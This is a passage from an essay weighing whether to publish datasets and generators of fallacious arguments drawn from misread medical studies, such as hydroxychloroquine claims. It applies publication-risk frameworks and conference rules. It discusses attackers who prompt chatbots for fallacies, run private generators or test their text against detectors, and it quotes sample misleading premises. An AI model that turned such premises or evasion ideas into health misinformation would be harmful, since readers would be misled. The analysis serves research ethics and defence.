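With a checklist for misread studies, a reviewer could ask whether the research involved people, whether it tested the drug and disease named in the claim, and whether it had a comparison group. Two of these questions would expose all three gaps in the hydroxychloroquine argument, and the reviewer would not need to know the names of any fallacies.

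The detection rates give a rough idea of what review could achieve for MisSynth. Suppose that 15% of the 901 fallacies are faulty. This may be optimistic, since the estimated share of GPT-4's premises that failed to bridge the gap in Missci was about 13% with one prompt and 33% with the other. If each reviewer catches a share *d* of the faults, independently of the others, then the number left after *k* reviewers is

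901 × 0.15 × (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

| Share of faults each reviewer catches | Left after one reviewer | Left after two |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, as for the third *BMJ* paper | 90 | 60 |
| 86%, as with the checklist | 19 | 3 |

The second row is optimistic, because missing information is easier to spot than bad reasoning, and two reviewers with the same checklist will tend to miss the same things. If false alarms were also as common as they were with the checklist, one reviewer would wrongly reject about 300 of the 766 good fallacies. This wouldn't matter much for training data, since a model can write more fallacies, but it would matter for a service meant to answer false claims quickly.

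### Correct explanations that are still open to misuse

So far, the question has been whether an explanation is right. Whether someone could misuse it is a separate question, and the answers don't always go together:

| Possible output | Is it correct? | Could it help a misinformer? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 study tested chloroquine only in cultured cells | Yes | Hardly |
| The claim wrongly assumes that what works in cells works in people, because the body consists of cells | Yes | Yes, after removing "wrongly assumes that" |
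| The Recovery trial says nothing about hydroxychloroquine because it tested another drug | No | Yes, to discredit the trial |
| Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 because the 2005 study used cells from primates | No | Hardly, because it is such a weak argument |

A medical expert would approve the first two outputs and reject the others. The review would usefully keep the third from readers, but it would let through the second, which contains a ready-made argument for the cure.

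Review for accuracy could even make a collection of fallacies more useful to an attacker. Reviewers would correct the descriptions of the studies and remove claims that were fair and premises that made no sense, so an attacker who downloaded the collection would have less sorting to do.

Judging the potential for misuse also takes different knowledge. A virologist can say that two coronaviruses may respond differently to a drug, but may not know which argument would persuade people in a Facebook group. Someone who studies online persuasion could judge that better, and could also suggest safer wording, such as replacing the second output in the table with the first. Glockner and colleagues don't describe any review of this kind in the Missci and MissciPlus papers, and neither do Poliakov and Shvai in theirs.

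### What does "consulting experts" mean after a download?

Consulting experts can be practical for an organisation that publishes explanations under its own name. A fact-checking website could have a specialist read each study and approve the explanation before it appears. If the explanation later turns out to be wrong, readers know whom to ask for a correction.

The advice is less practical for the people Glockner and colleagues most want to help, social media users who are unlikely to look for an expert. Whoever runs the system would have to arrange the review for them. As the cost calculation shows, this is possible for a few widely shared claims but not for every post.

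Even a careful review can go out of date. Glockner and colleagues note that scientific knowledge may change while Missci stays the same. Most of Missci's claims are about COVID-19 and were made while researchers were still learning about the disease. Experts should therefore date their approval of an explanation, and someone should review it again when important new evidence appears.

The advice to have an expert review the outputs doesn't restrain an attacker, who doesn't need a premise to be accurate. Missci, MissciPlus and the MisSynth fallacies are all available online, and people can copy the text without the ethics statement and use it without asking an expert.

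Later corrections have the same weakness, because they can't change copies that other people have already saved. Glockner and colleagues promise to remove a claim from Missci if the person who made it, the subject of the claim or the fact-checker asks them to. Poliakov and Shvai could delete any fallacies that a medical reviewer found to be wrong or dangerous.

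## Does publication help attackers or defenders more, and what can be released?

Researchers can't withdraw a dataset once others have copied it, so they have to weigh the risks before they publish. Publishing written fallacies probably helps attackers only a little, because people already misread studies without help and general models can write more fallacious premises. But it helps defenders less than publishing a software flaw does, because no update can correct the reasoning of everyone who sees a misleading post. The balance also depends on what researchers release, since a model trained to write fallacies helps an attacker much more than a paper about fallacies does.

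### How to weigh a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe developed their framework in response to the 2019 dispute over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. They consider only whether publishing research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. Open science has other benefits, such as economic growth and better oversight of laboratories, so research may still be worth publishing even if publication increases misuse on balance.

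| Factor | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession | Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other? | Would they have had the same insight, or known of the danger, anyway? |
| Capacity to absorb and apply | Can they understand it, is it enough to act on, and can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Can they understand it and use it for defence? |
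| Resources for finding solutions | – | How many more people will work on a defence? |
| Effective solutions | – | Is a good defence possible? |
| Cost of spreading solutions | – | Can someone install the defence centrally, or do many people have to act? |

Publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in it depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific insight mostly helps skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

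### Why software is a poor guide

People who favour open release often borrow their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing flaws often makes sense for software. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

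Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the locks, building by building, with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

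AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up, so this weakness has no simple fix. Warning people about fakes may also make them distrust genuine messages.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. They base this on argument, not measurement. They wrote before ChatGPT, when few people outside research and large companies could use a capable language model. Attackers now need much less help from research papers.

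### A decision for the whole field

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to existing work. If every team reasons this way, all the risky work gets published. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore exclude both arguments and tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

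This rule weakens the appeal to precedent in the MissciPlus ethics statement. Grover, PropaNews and Missci may show that generated falsehoods have defensive uses, but earlier publication of such material is not a reason to publish more of it.

The rule still allows researchers to consider what attackers can do for themselves, so it matters that people misread studies without help. General chatbots are a harder case because they are also products of AI research. It seems reasonable to count them among the tools attackers already have, since they would still be available even if everyone who collects fallacies stopped publishing.

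The field as a whole could also produce a much larger and more current collection than Missci, whose 184 arguments are mostly about old COVID-19 claims. MisSynth produced about 30 fallacies for each claim it started with, so applying it to 1,000 current claims would produce about 30,000. A searchable collection of that size could save an attacker some work, even if each fallacy were easy to write.

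### Applying the factors to written fallacies

There is good evidence that attackers already have access to misreadings, because every claim in Missci came from a fact-check of something people had said in public. The evidence that they can easily get the fallacious premises is less direct. GPT-4 usually wrote applicable premises in the Missci experiments, and newer models have argued at length for false theories. It is plausible that an attacker would ask a chatbot rather than search a research dataset, but this is a judgement.

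Attackers would have no trouble applying the material. The premises are short sentences in plain English, though an attacker still needs an audience.

A dataset like Missci therefore seems likely to help only a few attackers: those who have an audience and can find the dataset, but can't think of a bad argument or get a chatbot to write one. A trained generator would probably help more, including those whose requests general models refuse and who can't train a model themselves. Nobody has measured the size of either group.

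Defenders also had much of this knowledge already. HealthFeedback's reviewers had explained the errors before Missci's annotators turned them into premises. Researchers gained more because they got a shared format and a test for their models.

MissciPlus also provided a new warning that fact-checking software often accepts claims based on misread studies. Glockner and colleagues tested this using only the claims and passages from the studies, so they could have published the warning and everything needed to repeat the experiment without releasing any fallacious premises.

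Shevlane and Dafoe note that defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose many AI researchers could probably discover the same things themselves. If so, smaller fact-checking organisations may benefit most from open publication. This is also a judgement, since there is no record of who uses the datasets.

Publication brought more people into defensive work, though they may not have needed the data to be public. Poliakov and Shvai thank Max Glockner for "validating the initial idea" and giving feedback, so they could probably have asked him for a copy of the dataset. But other researchers may only discover that a dataset is useful after downloading it.

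The available defences are incomplete because the benefits of corrections and inoculation are modest and fade over time. Attackers exploit people's trust in published studies, but people would be worse off without that trust.

These defences also take a lot of work to spread. A correction has to reach each reader separately, and some readers will need to see it again, so a whole population's understanding of cell-culture studies can't be improved quickly.

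Chatbots are an exception, because a provider can change a model or its instructions once for all users. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5 rejected many more of the false claims in the August 2026 test, though the effect on true claims is unknown. Even so, misreading by a chatbot is much more like a software flaw than misreading by a person is, so researchers could tell the provider before publishing.

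### What each kind of release gives away

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing different ways of sharing research, not just publication and secrecy. The projects in this field have released different combinations of material:

| Release | Examples | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | None of these projects | The method, the results and a warning | The idea, and sometimes working prompts |
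| Data | Missci, MissciPlus, PropaNews, MisSynth | Examples for training and testing | False or fallacious text to copy |
| Detector | PropaNews (code), MisSynth (training code) | A tool to use or improve | A possible way to find out what goes undetected |
| Generator weights | Grover (smaller versions from June 2019, the largest from September) | As many examples as they want, and a model to study | Private output that no provider can block |
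| Vetted access | Grover's largest version until September 2019 | Much the same material, for approved users | Little, unless an approved user leaks it or lies |

The Missci and MissciPlus teams prompted existing models, so they had no specialised generator to withhold. The prompts therefore matter more here than they did for Grover. Once a paper includes a good prompt, withholding the fallacies generated with it gives little protection.

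A detector can also help attackers, who can test their text against it and post only what it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. The MisSynth classifiers pose less of a risk because they have no label for sound reasoning, so an attacker can't use them to find premises that pass as sound.

The university archive in Darmstadt lists Missci and MissciPlus as open access under the Apache 2.0 licence. The files are only 852 kilobytes and 1.06 megabytes. The Missci file also contains the fact-checking articles and the results of the human evaluation.

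Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose, including commercially, as long as they keep the required notices. The limits that Glockner and colleagues placed on real-world use in their papers are not part of the licence, so a company could train a health chatbot on the data without breaching it. A stricter licence might stop such a company but would hardly deter someone who sets out to deceive people.

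Researchers could also release only part of a dataset. For future versions of MissciPlus, they could publish the claims, the passages that undermine them and the fallacy classes, but share the fallacious premises only on request. Other teams could still test whether a model finds the right passages and rejects the claims. The researchers could also run a server that scores a model's premises against the hidden ones, which would keep the answers out of models' training data. But outsiders couldn't easily check the annotators' work. Withholding the existing premises would achieve little, since they are already public.

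### What language researchers do about dual use

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run from April to June 2022, of people who work on language technology. It defines dual use more narrowly than most, as the malicious reuse of research or tools developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended harm, such as gender bias in machine translation.

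Most respondents (77%) considered dual use somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to cause harm. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

Respondents often mentioned manipulation, including disinformation, as a possible harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the vulnerability of text generation at 3.8 and of datasets and evaluation at 3.1. Missci belongs to both areas. Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing the paper, and less after submitting it. But teams may still have to decide about access to their data or models after publication, as the Grover team did.

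The survey is weak evidence about researchers in general. Only 48 of the 256 people who started it finished, and nearly all of those 48 were from Europe or North America. People interested in misuse were probably more likely to complete it, though not all respondents were sympathetic (one wrote, "Please don't ruin science").

Kaffee and colleagues used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions. Five cover the work itself:

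1. Did the researchers state its intended use?
2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could it have military uses?
4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?

The other three cover prevention. Researchers have to say whether they used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to consider misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work for dual-use risks and approved it.

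For Missci, the answer to the first and fifth questions is clearly yes. But the checklist doesn't help a team decide what to do next. It has no question about whether attackers already have the knowledge, or whether defenders could manage with less than a full release. Kaffee and colleagues describe checklists as a starting point. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors would be a useful second step for any team that answers yes to the question about manipulation.

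### Which defenders would use it?

It is hard to estimate how much a release helps defenders without knowing who they are. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) looked for this information in 100 highly cited papers. They recorded whose claims each system would examine, who would use its output, and how and why they would use it.

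They found that 56% of the papers were vague about intended use. In 31%, the system would identify possible misinformation, but the researchers didn't say what would happen next. In 19%, the researchers presented a tool against misinformation without explaining how anyone would use it, and in 14% they didn't make clear whether the system would assist human fact-checkers or replace them. Some papers were vague in more than one way.

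The problem was especially common when systems produced explanations, which is also what a Missci model does. Only 6.25% of the accounts of how such systems would help mentioned who would use them, and in every case the users were professional journalists. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- name the intended users;
- explain how those people will use the system;
- consider people other than journalists;
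- check that the method fits the goal, using relevant research;
- test whether the proposed use works.

Glockner and colleagues followed some of this advice in the Missci paper. They name social media users as both the people whose claims the system would analyse and the readers of its explanations, and they cite research on debunking. But the main benefit that would justify publication will remain unproven until someone tests the explanations on those readers.

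Later fact-checking papers seem to aim for full automation less often, but they seem no clearer about intended use. Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, used a language model to classify 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. The share that aimed for full automation was 7.8%, down from 22.0% in the earlier study, while the share that aimed to generate justifications rose from 9.0% to 21.6%. Vague descriptions also became more common. These trends are approximate, because the model's labels overlapped with human labels by only about 35% in testing.

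### What conferences and model providers require

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major conferences on language technology, requires everyone who submits a paper to complete its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. One question is whether they discussed potential risks. The guidance mentions disinformation and dual use, and suggests precautions such as restricting access to models or publishing defences along with attacks. Researchers also have to address licences and intended use.

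Researchers may answer "no" to the question about risks in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* if they justify it properly. Krasnodbska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) answered "no", and a 2026 conference still accepted their paper. The paper reviewed existing research on the safety of language models, so it may have created few risks of its own.

However, under its current call for papers, ACL Rolling Review can reject a submission if the checklist is misleading or if the researchers haven't adequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns. A separate ethics section remains optional. Completed checklists now also appear with accepted papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

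NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, gives more specific advice in its handbook: researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Licences for data and models should also state the intended use and limitations. Missci's licence, Apache 2.0, states neither. NeurIPS also asks researchers to share enough code, data or model weights for others to check their work, but leaves them to reconcile this with controlled use.

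The Missci and MissciPlus papers already contain the kind of risk discussion that ACL Rolling Review asks for. Neither ACL Rolling Review's rules nor those of NeurIPS would clearly have prevented the release of the data. The NeurIPS advice on controlled use covers models, whereas this data is a collection of fallacious sentences.

Model providers can control access directly. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers can apply for adjusted safeguards in certain high-risk areas, but the two programmes it names cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, not misinformation research. An older version of the policy prohibited using Anthropic's products to provide false or misleading information about medicine, health or science. Such a rule could also affect researchers who want a model to write fallacies for a test, unless the provider makes an exception. Someone running a downloaded model on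 their own computer doesn't need a provider's permission for each request.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release can argue that secrecy would barely hinder attackers, because the false claims are already public and a chatbot can supply more reasons to believe them. Restrictions would mostly burden students, small fact-checking groups and researchers without the right university contacts. MisSynth shows that a team with little money can do useful work with open data. Outsiders can also find mistakes in released data, such as the harmless claims among MisSynth's generated examples.

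Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, that publishing software code can favour defenders because flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. Misread studies are also hard to keep secret. But Swire's argument also depends on someone being able to fix the flaw, and no one can completely fix people's tendency to misread studies.

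Most of the benefits require only that researchers can get the data, so a team could give it to anyone with a plausible defensive project instead of releasing it publicly. The case for restricting access is weaker for small datasets of old claims, such as Missci, where the danger is so slight that even a short application form may not be worth the trouble.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction is that attackers and defenders can use the same sentence, but an attacker needs no training to use it, while a defender has to reach readers and persuade them. A mistaken release also can't be undone, but researchers can release a restricted dataset later if it proves harmless. In the meantime, they can publish the findings and the undermining passages, which give defenders much of the benefit.

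But restricting access takes work, as Grover's developers found when they vetted applicants, and Kaffee and colleagues warn that it can obstruct legitimate uses. A team that restricts its data while others publish similar material accepts these drawbacks but does little to hinder attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is meant to prevent this, but it works only if other teams follow it too.

The case for restriction is strongest for a generator trained to produce persuasive misreadings, especially one that people could run privately. Releasing it would give attackers help that providers of general-purpose models might refuse, while defenders could use its output without having the model. The case is less clear for large collections of generated fallacies about current health claims. Sharing them only on request would barely inconvenience researchers, but it would offer little protection if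 the paper included the prompts used to generate them.
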